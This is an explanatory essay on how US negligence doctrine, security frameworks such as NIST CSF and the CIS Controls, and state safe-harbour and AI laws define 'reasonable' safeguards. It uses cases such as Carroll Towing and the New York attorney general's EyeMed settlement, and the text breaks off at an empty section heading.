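# Using external frameworks as benchmarks for reasonableness in security and AI safety enforcement

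## What "reasonable" means and what a framework is

Many American laws require companies to keep "reasonable" safeguards without listing what those safeguards are. Someone then has to decide, often after something has gone wrong, whether a particular company did enough. In data security, that person usually compares the company's safeguards with a benchmark from outside the law: a published framework for managing risk, a catalogue of specific protections, or evidence of what similar companies do. In most cases the company was not required to follow the benchmark, so its legal weight needs explaining. The reasoning behind this use of benchmarks predates computers, and two of the leading cases involve barges. California and New York have now passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and their enforcers will have to apply the same reasoning to AI testing, where the candidate benchmarks are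 much newer.

### Rules and standards

A legislature that wants to prevent harm can write a rule or a standard. A rule specifies the required conduct in advance, such as driving no faster than 65 miles an hour. A standard describes the conduct more generally, such as driving at a safe speed, and leaves a court or regulator to decide later whether a given driver met it. The duty to take reasonable care is a standard. It requires an organisation to act as a careful one would in the circumstances, but doesn't provide a fixed list of steps.

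The legal scholar Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares the two by cost. Rules usually cost more to write, because someone has to work out the right answer beforehand, but standards cost more to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them afterwards. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to behave as the law intends when they can cheaply find out what a rule requires than when a standard's content is settled only after they act.

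Detailed rules are poorly suited to data security because attackers change their methods faster than legislatures can update the law, and one statute has to cover both a dentist's office and a national retailer. New York's data-security law, the SHIELD Act, requires any business that holds New Yorkers' private information in electronic form to maintain "reasonable safeguards". For small businesses, the statute, which the New York State Senate publishes as *899 BB*, ties this duty to the size and complexity of the business, the nature and scope of its activities and the sensitivity of the information it collects. The same standard therefore requires quite different safeguards from the dentist's office and the retailer.

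The drawback is the one Kaplow described. A security manager who wants to know today whether passwords alone are enough cannot look up the answer. A good benchmark could reduce this problem by giving "reasonable" some specific meaning in advance, without a change in the law.

### Weighing a precaution against a risk

Courts have had to give content to "reasonable" for a long time in negligence, the part of law that makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. The best-known statement of the reasoning comes from the judge Learned Hand, in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). (The Second Circuit is the federal appeals court that covers New York.)

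On 4 January 1944, two men from a tug did a poor job of checking and readjusting the mooring lines of a row of barges in New York Harbor. Six barges broke adrift. One, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole near the barge's bottom. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but its bargee, or attendant, had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The barge lost its cargo of flour and sank. The question was whether its owner had been careless in leaving it unattended.

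Hand went through a century of decisions on absent bargees and concluded that they yielded no general rule. He thought none was possible, because the danger varies with place and time: it is greater in a storm, or in a crowded harbour where tugs are constantly shifting barges about. The owner's duty depends instead on three variables: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L, for loss), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for skipping a precaution when

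B < P × L

A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. A retailer's staff can reach customer records from home with only a password. Suppose the chance that a thief gets in with a stolen password is 4% a year, and that a theft would cost the customers $3 million in total. Then P × L is $120,000 a year. Multifactor authentication, which demands a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, would cost $30,000 a year and, for simplicity, would stop all such thefts. The burden is smaller than the expected loss, so the retailer owes its customers the precaution. It would not owe them a $500,000 rebuilding of its network to remove the same risk. (A stricter version of the test sets the added cost of each further precaution against the added harm it prevents.)

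If the probability is 0.5% instead of 4%, P × L falls to $15,000, and the retailer no longer has to buy anything. The answer depends on a probability that the retailer almost certainly does not know to within a factor of eight. Hand put no numbers into his formula and offered the algebra only to make the idea clearer. He held only that, in a busy wartime harbour, the barge owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had some excuse for being away. He left open whether the owner also needed one at night, remarking that custom might be different then and, if so, that perhaps it should control.

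### What everybody else does

Industry custom, meaning what comparable companies do, is attractive evidence because the court doesn't have to estimate P. If most careful firms in a trade have bought a device, they presumably found it worth the money, but a whole trade can also be careless.

Hand had dealt with that problem fifteen years earlier, in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when an easterly gale caught them off the New Jersey coast, and each lost a barge. The weather bureau had been broadcasting forecasts twice a day, and four other tows had taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater after hearing the morning report or a similar one. The evening report was worse, but neither tug heard it because the only radios aboard were the crews' private sets, which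 did not work. The master of the *Montrose* admitted that he would certainly have taken shelter if he had received such a report.

The tugs' owner could point out that only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios, but Hand did not accept this as an answer. A receiving set cost little, worked reasonably well if maintained, and protected tows that had almost no other way of learning about the danger. He wrote that common practice and reasonable prudence usually coincide, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" and "Courts must in the end say what is required." Formally the court held the tugs unseaworthy, but judges have cited the passage in negligence cases ever since.

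Hand found that there was "no custom at all" about radios, since some tugs had them and some did not. He reasoned that when some operators have thought a device necessary, a court may say that they were right and the others too slack. People often remember the case as condemning a settled industry practice, which overstates it a little. Hand's narrower point is the more useful half of the opinion for a regulator, because in a young field a few firms will often have adopted a safeguard well before the rest.

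New York's leading case on custom is Judge Fuchsberg's opinion in *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982). In July 1976, Vincent Trimarco was getting out of his bathtub when its sliding glass door shattered and cut him badly. The door was ordinary glass, though he and his wife had assumed it was safety glass. To show that the landlord should have replaced it, Trimarco presented experts who testified that shatterproof doors had been in common use since at least the early 1950s. He also presented bulletins from safety organisations and federal agencies that warned against using plain glass in such places. The landlord's managing agent agreed that, since at least 1965, landlords who installed shower glass had customarily used plastic or safety glass.

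Fuchsberg, writing for New York's highest court, held that this evidence was enough to go to a jury. A custom need not be universal, but it must be well enough defined within the same line of business that the defendant either knew of it or was negligent in not knowing. Following the custom may show due care, and ignoring it may show negligence if the departure caused the accident. The jury must also find the custom reasonable, since customs "run the gamut of merit like everything else".

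His account of why custom persuades fits Hand's variables fairly well. A common practice reflects the experience of many people, so it is some evidence of whether the risk is worth guarding against. It also shows that the precaution works in ordinary operation, which is relevant to the burden, and that the defendant had a chance to learn the safer way.

Trimarco still had to try his case again. The trial judge had let the jury hear about a 1972 New York statute that required safety glass in bathroom enclosures, but had warned them that it did not cover doors already installed, such as Trimarco's. The high court found that admitting the statute had prejudiced the landlord despite the warning, and ordered a new trial on liability. That result is a reason for caution when measuring a company against a document written for others.

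Courts treat published recommendations much as they treat custom, even though experts can recommend what hardly anyone does. *Incentives or Obligations*, Rafal Fryc's article on AI standards for the Future of Privacy Forum, collects decisions on the point. In a suit against a school district, a South Carolina court called industry standards and customs "often highly probative". A federal court in Florida, in a case against a cruise line, held that advisory guidelines, "while not conclusive, are admissible as bearing on the standard of care". Neither case concerned AI, so they support an argument about AI only by analogy. The limit on custom as evidence also applies to standards. In 2023 a federal trial court in Wisconsin cited *The T.J. Hooper* along with a 2013 decision of the federal appeals court in Chicago, which had said that even formal industry standards do not settle whether somebody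 was negligent.

### Two security documents

The Cybersecurity Framework comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical guidance and does not penalise anyone for ignoring it. NIST published the current version, 2.0, in February 2024 (NIST, 2024). The framework's core is a list of outcomes grouped under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The functions are divided into 22 categories, which are divided into 106 subcategories. Each subcategory briefly describes a desirable outcome, such as that an organisation has backups of its data and has tested them. NIST warns that the outcomes are "not a checklist of actions to perform", and that its published examples of how to achieve them are not a baseline of required actions either.

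An organisation uses the list by writing profiles. A Current Profile records which outcomes it achieves now and how far, and a Target Profile records which ones it wants to achieve. The organisation compares the two and plans how to close the gaps. It can also rate how rigorously it manages risk on a scale of four tiers: Partial, Risk Informed, Repeatable and Adaptive. An organisation at the Partial tier handles security case by case and may be barely aware of the risks its suppliers bring. At the Adaptive tier, it continually adjusts its practices as threats change, and its executives monitor security risk alongside financial risk. NIST encourages organisations to move to a higher tier when the risks are greater or when a cost-benefit analysis shows a feasible and cost-effective reduction in risk, which is similar to Hand's reasoning.

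The important thing for an enforcer is that the company chooses its own target. Two firms can both truthfully claim to use the framework while one of them is far less secure than the other. (NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has the same architecture of functions, categories and subcategories.)

The CIS Controls, from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, are much closer to a to-do list. Version 8.1 contains 153 steps, which CIS calls safeguards and sorts into three implementation groups according to an enterprise's risk profile and resources. Every enterprise should start with the first group, which has 56 safeguards against the most common attacks. CIS calls this group an "emerging minimum standard" of information security for all enterprises, a description that would appeal to a lawyer arguing for a minimum standard of reasonable security. The second group adds 74 safeguards, and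 the third adds another 23 for organisations that have security experts on staff and sensitive data to protect.

CIS uses "Control" for a family of related steps, but in general security usage a control is one specific safeguard whose presence somebody can check. A framework is the larger structure an organisation uses to decide which controls it needs.

Both documents cover the retailer's login problem, and they treat it very differently:

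| Subject | NIST outcome | CIS measure |
|---|---|---|
| Proving who is logging in | PR.AA-03: "Users, services, and hardware are authenticated" | 6.3: accounts set up to require multifactor authentication, divided by all accounts on externally exposed and third-party applications |
| Limiting what each person can reach | PR.AA-05: a policy defines access permissions; the organisation enforces and reviews them, and gives people no more access than they need | 6.8: share of accounts with an assigned role; an automatic fail if the last review is more than twelve months old |

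A retailer that relies on passwords alone could argue that it meets the NIST outcome for logins, because it authenticates its users and the wording does not mention a second factor. An investigator who disagreed would have to rely on the surrounding category, under which an organisation manages access in proportion to the risk it has assessed, and argue that passwords alone are not enough for that risk. Under the CIS measure, the investigator calculates the share of accounts that require a second factor, so 870 out of 1,000 accounts gives a score of 87%.

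However, CIS sets no pass mark for that percentage, and the safeguard applies only where the application supports multifactor authentication. The 130 accounts without it might belong to an obsolete system with nothing of value on it, or to the people who run the customer database. The access-review measure has a fixed cut-off, but CIS assigns that safeguard only to the third implementation group, so a small firm that fails it has not fallen below what CIS expects of small firms. A checkable control gives an enforcer a firm fact, but the enforcer still has to apply Hand's three variables to decide whether that fact amounts to unreasonable conduct.

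### Who has to prove harm

How much a missing safeguard matters also depends on who brings the case. A private person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant fell short, that this caused an injury, and how large the injury was. *Carroll Towing* shows how strict the causation requirement can be. The bargee's absence could not be blamed for the barges breaking loose, because the tug's men would have ignored any protest from him. The *Anna C*'s owner therefore recovered in full for the propeller damage. But the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking, because a man aboard could have called for help.

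A customer of the password-only retailer would also have to show causation. If the thief came in through a flaw in the web store, the missing second factor at the staff login did not cause the theft, however far below the benchmark the login's security was.

A regulator can often skip much of this. A business violates the SHIELD Act by failing to maintain reasonable safeguards, and the attorney general may ask a court to order it to stop and to pay civil penalties. The text published by the New York State Senate does not require an actual theft or an injured customer before the attorney general can act, and it bars private suits under the section. *Data Breach Liability in New York*, from the law firm Warshaw Burstein, lists penalties of up to $5,000 per violation and notes that breaking the statute does not in itself create civil liability to customers. Customers have to bring some other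 claim, such as negligence, and meet its burden of proof.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, falls somewhere in between. It treats poor security as an unfair practice. According to the trade publication CLM's summary of the test, the practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injuries that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that are not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The agency can therefore act before a breach occurs, but it must still show actual or likely harm.

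The FTC's judgement draws on considerations similar to Hand's. *"Reasonable" Cybersecurity in Forty-Seven Cases* (Atlantic Council Cyber Statecraft Initiative, 2024) groups them under the foreseeability of the attack, the availability and cost of a fix, and the agency's own earlier actions. Under foreseeability it lists expert warnings, industry practice and prior attacks. An outside benchmark can supply the first two directly, before anyone has suffered a loss.

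## Finding what legal force a statute gives a framework

An outside benchmark normally enters a case as evidence, and the judge or jury decides how much weight it deserves. A legislature can change that by requiring companies to follow a framework, protecting those that do, or only making companies disclose whether they do. Anyone judging a company's conduct therefore has to start with the statute. A company that falls short of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework might violate one law but only lose a defence under another.

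### Six forms, from strongest to weakest

The table orders the forms by how much legal pressure each puts on a company to follow a framework. The middle column shows how each form would apply to the retailer whose staff log in with only a password, if a thief used a stolen password to take customer records.

| Form | Effect on the retailer | Laws that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Required programme | It breaks the law if it has no programme that takes account of the framework, even without a theft | Colorado's 2024 AI act (repealed before it took effect); Montana's 2025 law on AI in critical infrastructure |
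| Rebuttable presumption | If it met the stated conditions, the court presumes reasonable care, and the regulator must prove that a password was not enough | Colorado's 2024 AI act |
| Affirmative defence | It escapes liability for certain claims if it proves that it followed the framework | Ohio's and Utah's data-breach laws; in part, Texas's 2025 AI law |
| Factor that lowers penalties | It is still liable but may pay less | Connecticut's data-breach law; Texas's for smaller businesses; the federal rule for health data |
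| Duty to disclose | It must publish how it uses outside standards, but may choose which to use | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both on frontier AI |
| Silence | Either side may offer the framework as evidence of what was reasonable | New York's SHIELD Act |

A form near the top of the table isn't always better for a regulator. A required programme gives the regulator a violation to charge, whereas presumptions and defences both protect the company and differ in who has to persuade the court. Suppose the retailer followed a framework on paper, and the evidence on whether its login security was good enough is evenly balanced. The regulator loses under a presumption, but under an affirmative defence the retailer loses if its records are too poor to prove that it followed the framework in practice.

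A regulator who treats the frameworks in a safe-harbour statute as requirements has misread the statute. A company does not break the law by failing to qualify for the statute's defence, and it can still argue that its security was reasonable.

Even where the statute doesn't mention a framework, following one can affect how much money is at stake. Fryc notes that when courts decide on punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant, they tend to treat adherence to industry standards as a sign of good faith. He also describes exceptions, including one manufacturer that followed the standards but resisted safer designs for economic reasons, and another that knew of a remaining risk and neither warned of it nor fixed it. In both cases, what the companies knew counted against them, so an investigator has reason to ask for internal emails as well as compliance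 certificates.

### Ohio's safe harbour

Ohio's safe harbour for data breaches took effect in November 2018. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *New State-Level Safe Harbor Statutes Attempt to Curb Data Breach Litigation Risks* (2025), it was the first safe harbour in a state data-privacy law and became the model for later ones. Under the Ohio Revised Code chapter *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, it is open to almost any organisation that handles personal information, including nonprofits, banks and universities.

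To qualify, the organisation must create, maintain and comply with a written cybersecurity programme. The programme must include administrative, technical and physical safeguards, and be designed to protect against anticipated threats and the kind of unauthorised access that leads to identity theft. Its appropriate scale depends on the organisation's size, complexity, activities and resources, the sensitivity of the information, and the cost and availability of security tools. These factors include the burden of precautions from Hand's formula, but not the probability of an attack.

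The programme must also "reasonably conform" to a recognised framework. A company can choose among these routes:

- Any company may use the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, the CIS Controls, the ISO/IEC 27000 family of international security standards, FedRAMP (the federal government's scheme for assessing cloud services), or either of two more detailed NIST catalogues, SP 800-171 and SP 800-53. It may also combine them.
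- A company subject to certain federal security laws, such as those for health or financial data, may use those laws instead, but its programme must reasonably conform to the whole of the one it picks.
- A company may use the payment-card industry's security standard only together with one of the general frameworks.

When the publisher issues a final revision, the company has one year to adopt it. A company relying on the NIST framework therefore had until February 2025 to adopt version 2.0.

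Ohio's legislature never defined "reasonably conforms". The section headed "Reasonable conformance" is circular, because it provides that a programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework if it reasonably conforms to the current version of a listed framework. The court therefore still has to judge reasonableness, but it judges the match between the programme and the framework rather than the security itself.

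How much that helps depends on the framework. If the retailer chose the CIS Controls, the parties would argue about whether a second factor on 87% of the relevant accounts is close enough. If it chose the NIST framework, it also set its own target, so it could claim to conform by setting a modest target and meeting it. A customer's lawyer would answer that the statute separately requires a programme designed to protect against anticipated threats, and that password theft is among the most widely anticipated. I expect that answer would succeed fairly often, but the statute's text doesn't guarantee it.

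A company that meets all these requirements has a defence to tort claims (lawsuits over wrongs such as negligence) that blame a data breach on a failure to implement reasonable security controls. The defence does not cover claims for breach of contract and, on its face, does not protect the company against a regulator enforcing a statute.

According to the Ohio Legislature's own analysis, a defendant who proves an affirmative defence is not liable for damages. The Akron Legal News objected early on that the act contains no such wording and so is "not really a safe harbor", and reported that Kevin Bacon, a state senator who sponsored the act, agreed. The objection is probably too strong, because the legislature's reading is the ordinary meaning of "affirmative defence", but the company still has to prove that it qualifies.

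Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Affirmative defense* section for the insurance industry, a licensed insurer that satisfies the state's mandatory security chapter gains a similar defence to tort claims. The same documents can then be both legally required and useful as a defence.

### Utah, Connecticut, Texas and health data

By October 2025, the National Law Review's *Incident Response Defenses* (2025) listed seven states with defences of this general kind, including one in Oklahoma due to start in 2026. The defences vary a good deal.

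Utah's 2021 law is more generous than Ohio's in most respects. Quinn Emanuel notes that a company may use its own "reasonable security program" if the programme meets certain requirements, and that the company need only "reasonably" comply with whatever programme it has. Troutman Pepper (2021) adds that the defence is apparently not limited to tort claims. But a company loses the defence if it had actual notice of a threat and did nothing to remedy it. If a consultant had warned the retailer that criminals were trading its staff passwords, and the retailer had ignored the warning, it could not use the defence.

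Connecticut's law, also from 2021, protects a company only from punitive damages. Customers can still recover their losses, and the protection does not apply if the company was grossly negligent or acted wilfully or wantonly. Companies get six months to adopt a revised framework, half of what Ohio allows.

Texas's SB 2610 (2025) covers businesses with fewer than 250 employees and likewise blocks only punitive damages, which Texas calls exemplary damages. Its requirements increase with the size of the business. Businesses with fewer than 20 employees need simple measures, including password policies and staff training. Those with 20 to 99 must meet requirements that include the first implementation group of the CIS Controls, and those with 100 to 249 need a programme based on one of the recognised frameworks. For the middle group, the legislature has picked the framework and the level, which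 removes much of the choice that makes Ohio's law hard to apply.

Iowa's 2023 law lets a company use the defence only if it spends at least as much on running its programme as its "maximum probable loss value". Quinn Emanuel gives the example of a company with $5 million in probable losses, which would have to spend at least $5 million. Under Learned Hand's test, a company has to take a precaution only if it costs less than the harm it prevents. Iowa's rule counts spending whether or not it prevents any harm, so it could require more spending than a careful firm would choose.

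Congress used a gentler form for health data in January 2021, when it amended the HITECH Act, a federal law on electronic health records. The amendment requires the Department of Health and Human Services to consider whether a health provider, insurer or contractor had "recognized security practices" in place for at least the previous twelve months. These include NIST standards and practices written for the health sector. An organisation that proves it had them may get a smaller fine, an earlier end to an audit or milder settlement terms, but it must still obey the federal security rule for health data. The department may not increase a fine because an organisation lacks the recognised practices.

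### Do safe harbours work?

There is little case law so far. The database Counsel Stack, in its copy of the Ohio Revised Code's *Safe harbor requirements* (2018), links two decisions to the main section, both from 2025, and neither appears to test the defence. In the Court of Claims of Ohio's *Gales v. Ohio Lottery Comm* (2025), lottery players sued over a breach, and the judge dismissed their tort claims for lack of jurisdiction rather than on the quality of the lottery's security. In the other case, against the benefits company CBIZ, Bloomberg Law's *CBIZ Benefits Beats Some Privacy Claims in Cyberattack Lawsuit* (2025) reports that a negligence claim survived a motion to dismiss. That reveals little about the safe harbour, since a defendant usually has to prove an affirmative defence with evidence at a later stage. In 2021, Troutman Pepper described the possibly wider reach of Utah's defence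 as untested.

The case for safe harbours is that they give companies some certainty and a reason to invest in security before a breach. In a 2018 passage that Quinn Emanuel quotes, Ohio's legislative staff predicted that the act would make some plaintiffs less likely to sue and let courts dispose of cases faster. They did not predict its effect on the number of breaches. A proper test of the act's effect on security would compare security spending or breach rates in Ohio with those in similar states that have no such law. This would be difficult because many of the same companies operate in both.

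The statute provides less certainty than it first appears to. The law firm ZwillGen observed that the listed standards differ in how much work they take, and asked why a business would choose the demanding NIST SP 800-53 when the slimmer SP 800-171 earns the same defence. It also expected companies to find it hard to prove that they qualify. A retailer that is sued might spend heavily on experts to show that its programme reasonably conformed to a listed standard, which would cost about as much as showing that its security was reasonable.

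Critics object that safe-harbour laws reward paperwork. In 2024 the governors of Florida and West Virginia vetoed safe-harbour bills, and Florida's Ron DeSantis argued in his veto letter that protecting companies for substantially complying with standards would encourage them to do the minimum. Ohio's law partly addresses this by requiring a company to comply with its programme, not just write one. The objection is stronger against frameworks that let the company set its own target than against a specified group of CIS safeguards, where an investigator can check whether the work was done.

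In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Hand held that courts can find that an entire trade has fallen short of reasonable care. A full affirmative defence takes away part of that power, because a company that followed an outdated framework can win even if the judge thinks the framework was too weak. A rule that only reduces penalties preserves the power, and so does a rebuttable presumption, since the other side can show that careful firms had moved beyond the framework. For a young field whose best practice may look careless in two years, I think either is safer than a full defence.

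A framework-based defence at least requires a company to follow a framework in return for protection. Tennessee's 2024 law protects companies from class actions over cybersecurity events unless they were grossly negligent or guilty of wilful and wanton misconduct. It requires no framework, so it is hard to see how it gives companies any new reason to buy better security. According to Crowell & Moring, Nebraska adopted a class-action shield in 2025.

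### Colorado's AI act and its replacement

Colorado was the first state to build outside AI frameworks into a general duty of care. Its 2024 act, SB 24-205, covered "high-risk" AI systems, which make or substantially contribute to important decisions about people, such as whether to offer them a job or a loan. The act, codified in the Colorado Revised Statutes from *§ 6-1-1701. Definitions* (2024) onward, required developers and deployers (the organisations that use the systems) to take reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination.

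Most deployers also had to run a risk management programme that was reasonable "considering" NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard for managing AI), or another recognised framework at least as strict as the act. The attorney general could designate other frameworks. The deployer's size, the nature of its systems and the sensitivity of its data also counted. The act thus required a programme and used the frameworks to help decide whether it was reasonable, which is a looser requirement than the mandatory adherence Fryc describes.

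A deployer that met these duties, and others such as yearly impact assessments and notices to consumers, gained a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. Developers could gain the same presumption, but mainly by meeting documentation and disclosure duties that did not refer to an outside framework. To gain the presumption, a large lender using a credit model would have needed a risk programme that was reasonable in light of NIST's framework or one of the alternatives, but the firm that built the model would not have needed one.

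The separate affirmative defence required a company to discover and cure its own violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and to be otherwise in compliance with a framework. The programme clause accepted either NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, but the defence clause joined them with "and", so on a literal reading a company relying on those two had to satisfy both. It could instead rely on another recognised framework or one designated by the attorney general. The company carried the burden of proof, and neither the presumption nor the defence applied outside an enforcement action by the attorney general.

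None of this took effect. Lowenstein Sandler reports that the starting date slipped from February to 30 June 2026, and that Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. Commentators have described the revision differently at different stages, so the best source is the enacted text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). It contains no general duty of reasonable care, no presumption, no required risk programme and no mention of NIST or ISO. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) also notes that the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination is gone.

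The duties the new law kept are mostly about information and recourse. Developers must give deployers documentation on a system's uses and limits. Deployers must notify people when they use automated technology for an important decision, explain an adverse outcome within thirty days, and give people a way to correct wrong data. They must also offer a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". Before suing, the attorney general must normally give a company notice and sixty days to cure the violation, if a cure is possible. This requirement doesn't apply to knowing or repeated violations, and it expires at the start of 2030. A company can therefore get time to fix a problem without following any framework.

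The law expressly gives companies no defence to claims under other laws, including Colorado's laws against discrimination. In a discrimination case, the court must divide fault between the developer and the deployer, and either might offer the NIST framework to show that it was more careful. The framework would then be ordinary evidence, as it would be under any statute that does not mention it. The law should take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it.

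### Texas and Montana

Texas's HB 149, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025, has a defence that sounds like Colorado's. Fryc summarises it as protecting developers and deployers that comply with NIST's framework or another recognised one, but the provision he cites is narrower. A defendant escapes liability if it discovers the violation itself through one of several channels, such as outside feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review. Framework compliance matters for the internal review, which counts only if the company substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. The provision doesn't obviously protect a company that follows NIST's framework faithfully but first learns of its violation from the attorney general.

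The act's main prohibitions also require intent, such as the intent to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. Following the framework is thus a condition for excusing a company that finds its own mistakes, not a measure of how much care the company owed. A regulator will find little in it to use as a benchmark for reasonable testing.

Montana's SB 212 (2025) requires a deployer that lets AI control a critical infrastructure facility to have a reasonable risk management policy that considers NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a similar one. The deployer must consider a framework but need not follow all of it. A power company could study a NIST recommendation, record why it was unsuitable and leave it out, and an enforcer would then have to challenge those reasons. The enforcer would have a much simpler case if the company had no record of having looked at any framework.

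Other states have proposed stronger versions. Fryc describes a Washington bill, HB 2157, under which a company that followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 would be presumed to meet the bill's requirements. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would shield developers from product-liability suits if, among other things, they tested their systems in line with "industry best practices" and filed a data sheet with the attorney general. The data sheet is easy to check, but nobody has settled what the best practices are, so a court would have to decide that before granting the protection.

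### California's SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the closest any state legislature has come to a general reasonable-care duty for the most advanced AI models. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and some models derived from them. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

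The bill required each developer to write a safety and security protocol, and listed four considerations for deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of the protocol
- how faithfully the developer had implemented and followed it
- whether, in quality and implementation, it was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models
- how rigorously the developer had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm

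All four were relevant, but none was conclusive. Developers also had to consider industry best practices and applicable guidance from NIST, the federal AI Safety Institute, a California state agency and other reputable standard-setting bodies. Following that guidance would not have been a defence, nor would departing from it automatically have been a violation.

This was more useful to an enforcer than a bare reference to "reasonable care", because it identified the evidence to collect. An enforcer could largely rely on records to establish whether a developer had followed its own protocol. The comparison with other developers wrote industry custom into the statute, but only a handful of companies build comparably powerful models. If they all skipped the same test, the comparison would make each of them look careful. Because the comparison was not conclusive, a court could still have relied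 on the other considerations and reached the answer Hand gave about the tugs.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, whether or not they were used in high-risk settings, and might miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. The following year California enacted SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure and has no equivalent general duty of care.

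## How state attorneys general have measured reasonable security

New York's SHIELD Act leaves the choice of security benchmarks to the state's attorney general, Letitia James. In the settlements described here, her office mostly used the company's own rules, warnings the company had received, and binding rules for its industry. In 2016, California's attorney general instead chose a single catalogue, the CIS Controls, as the minimum for every organisation that holds personal information.

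### The text of the SHIELD Act

The Act's duty to maintain reasonable safeguards took effect on 21 March 2020, according to IRMI's *The New York SHIELD Act Reasonable Security Requirement*. Under the text that FindLaw publishes, a business complies if its security programme includes three kinds of reasonable safeguards, which the Act illustrates with fourteen items:

- **Administrative:** put someone in charge of the programme, identify foreseeable risks, assess whether existing safeguards control them, train staff, choose capable service providers and bind them by contract, and adjust the programme as the business changes.
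- **Technical:** assess the risks in network and software design and in the handling of information, detect and respond to attacks, and regularly test the key controls.
- **Physical:** assess the risks of storage and disposal, detect and respond to intrusions, protect information from unauthorised access, and erase it within a reasonable time after the business stops needing it.

It isn't clear whether a business must do all fourteen. The Act introduces each group with "such as the following", which suggests examples, but joins the items with "and", which suggests a complete list.

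The section doesn't name NIST or CIS, and it doesn't mention passwords, multifactor authentication or encryption. Most of its items are activities, such as assessing risks, and an investigator would need another source to conclude from a duty to assess risks that logins need a second factor.

The Act's adjustment for small businesses applies broadly because a business needs to meet only one of three tests to count as small: fewer than fifty employees, under $3 million in revenue in each of the last three years, or under $5 million in assets. An online retailer with forty staff and $200 million in sales would qualify.

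A business can also comply with the Act by being a "compliant regulated entity", meaning one that is subject to another set of data-security rules and follows them. The Act lists the federal rules for financial firms, the rules under HIPAA (the federal law on health information), New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial companies, and any other data-security rules of a federal or New York agency. A company that followed NIST's Cybersecurity Framework might argue that it qualifies under the last category, since NIST is a federal agency. That argument looks weak because the framework is voluntary, so companies are not "subject to" it.

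A hospital that complies with HIPAA's rules also complies with the SHIELD Act's safeguards duty. This makes some cases harder to bring, because the attorney general must show that the hospital broke the federal rules before she can charge it with violating the state duty.

The Act treats a violation as a breach of section 349, New York's general ban on deceptive business practices, with civil penalties of up to $5,000 per violation.

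### EyeMed and its own rules

EyeMed manages vision benefits, and some of its clients sent enrolment data to one of its email accounts. On 24 June 2020, three months after the safeguards duty took effect, an attacker logged in to that account with a password. The intrusion lasted about a week and exposed six years of emails containing information on roughly 2.1 million people.

The New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* with EyeMed lists four failures. The breached email account had no multifactor authentication, its password was too weak, EyeMed's logs were too poor to show which emails the attacker had read, and EyeMed had left old messages in the account instead of moving them somewhere safer.

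To show that EyeMed should have required a second factor, the attorney general's office cited the company's own practice rather than a framework. It pointed out that EyeMed had for years required a second factor from anyone who used its VPN, the encrypted connection into its network. The office treated the password similarly, noting that EyeMed required at least twelve characters for administrators but only eight for this account.

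Judging a company's security against its own practice is much like Judge Fuchsberg's reasoning about custom in *Trimarco v. Klein*, but a company's own practice is better evidence than its industry's. EyeMed plainly knew about multifactor authentication because it was already using it.

The reasoning can also penalise a company for having started to add a safeguard. EyeMed had begun adding multifactor authentication to its email accounts before the attack, and finished that September. A company that had never bought the technology would not have left this evidence against itself, and a careful company might well protect its network before its mailboxes. The attorney general focused on the account that was attacked. Anyone could reach it from a web browser and it held a large volume of sensitive information, so it should have been among the first things protected.

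The finding on logs relied partly on the Office 365 licences EyeMed bought before and after the attack. The first kept logs for no more than 90 days and did not record what a user did inside a mailbox. The second kept logs for up to a year and recorded when someone opened a message. American courts generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof of earlier carelessness, partly so that defendants aren't afraid to make repairs. No judge applies that rule in a settlement, but an investigator preparing for trial would want other evidence that the better licence was worth buying before the attack.

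The phrase "industry standards" does appear in the findings, but it comes from EyeMed's privacy policy, which told customers that the company followed "generally accepted industry standards" to protect their information. The attorney general concluded that EyeMed had violated section 349 as well as the SHIELD Act, but did not identify those standards. When a company makes such a promise, an enforcer could also allege deception and has a reason to ask which standards the company meant.

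### Warnings, federal rules and old patches

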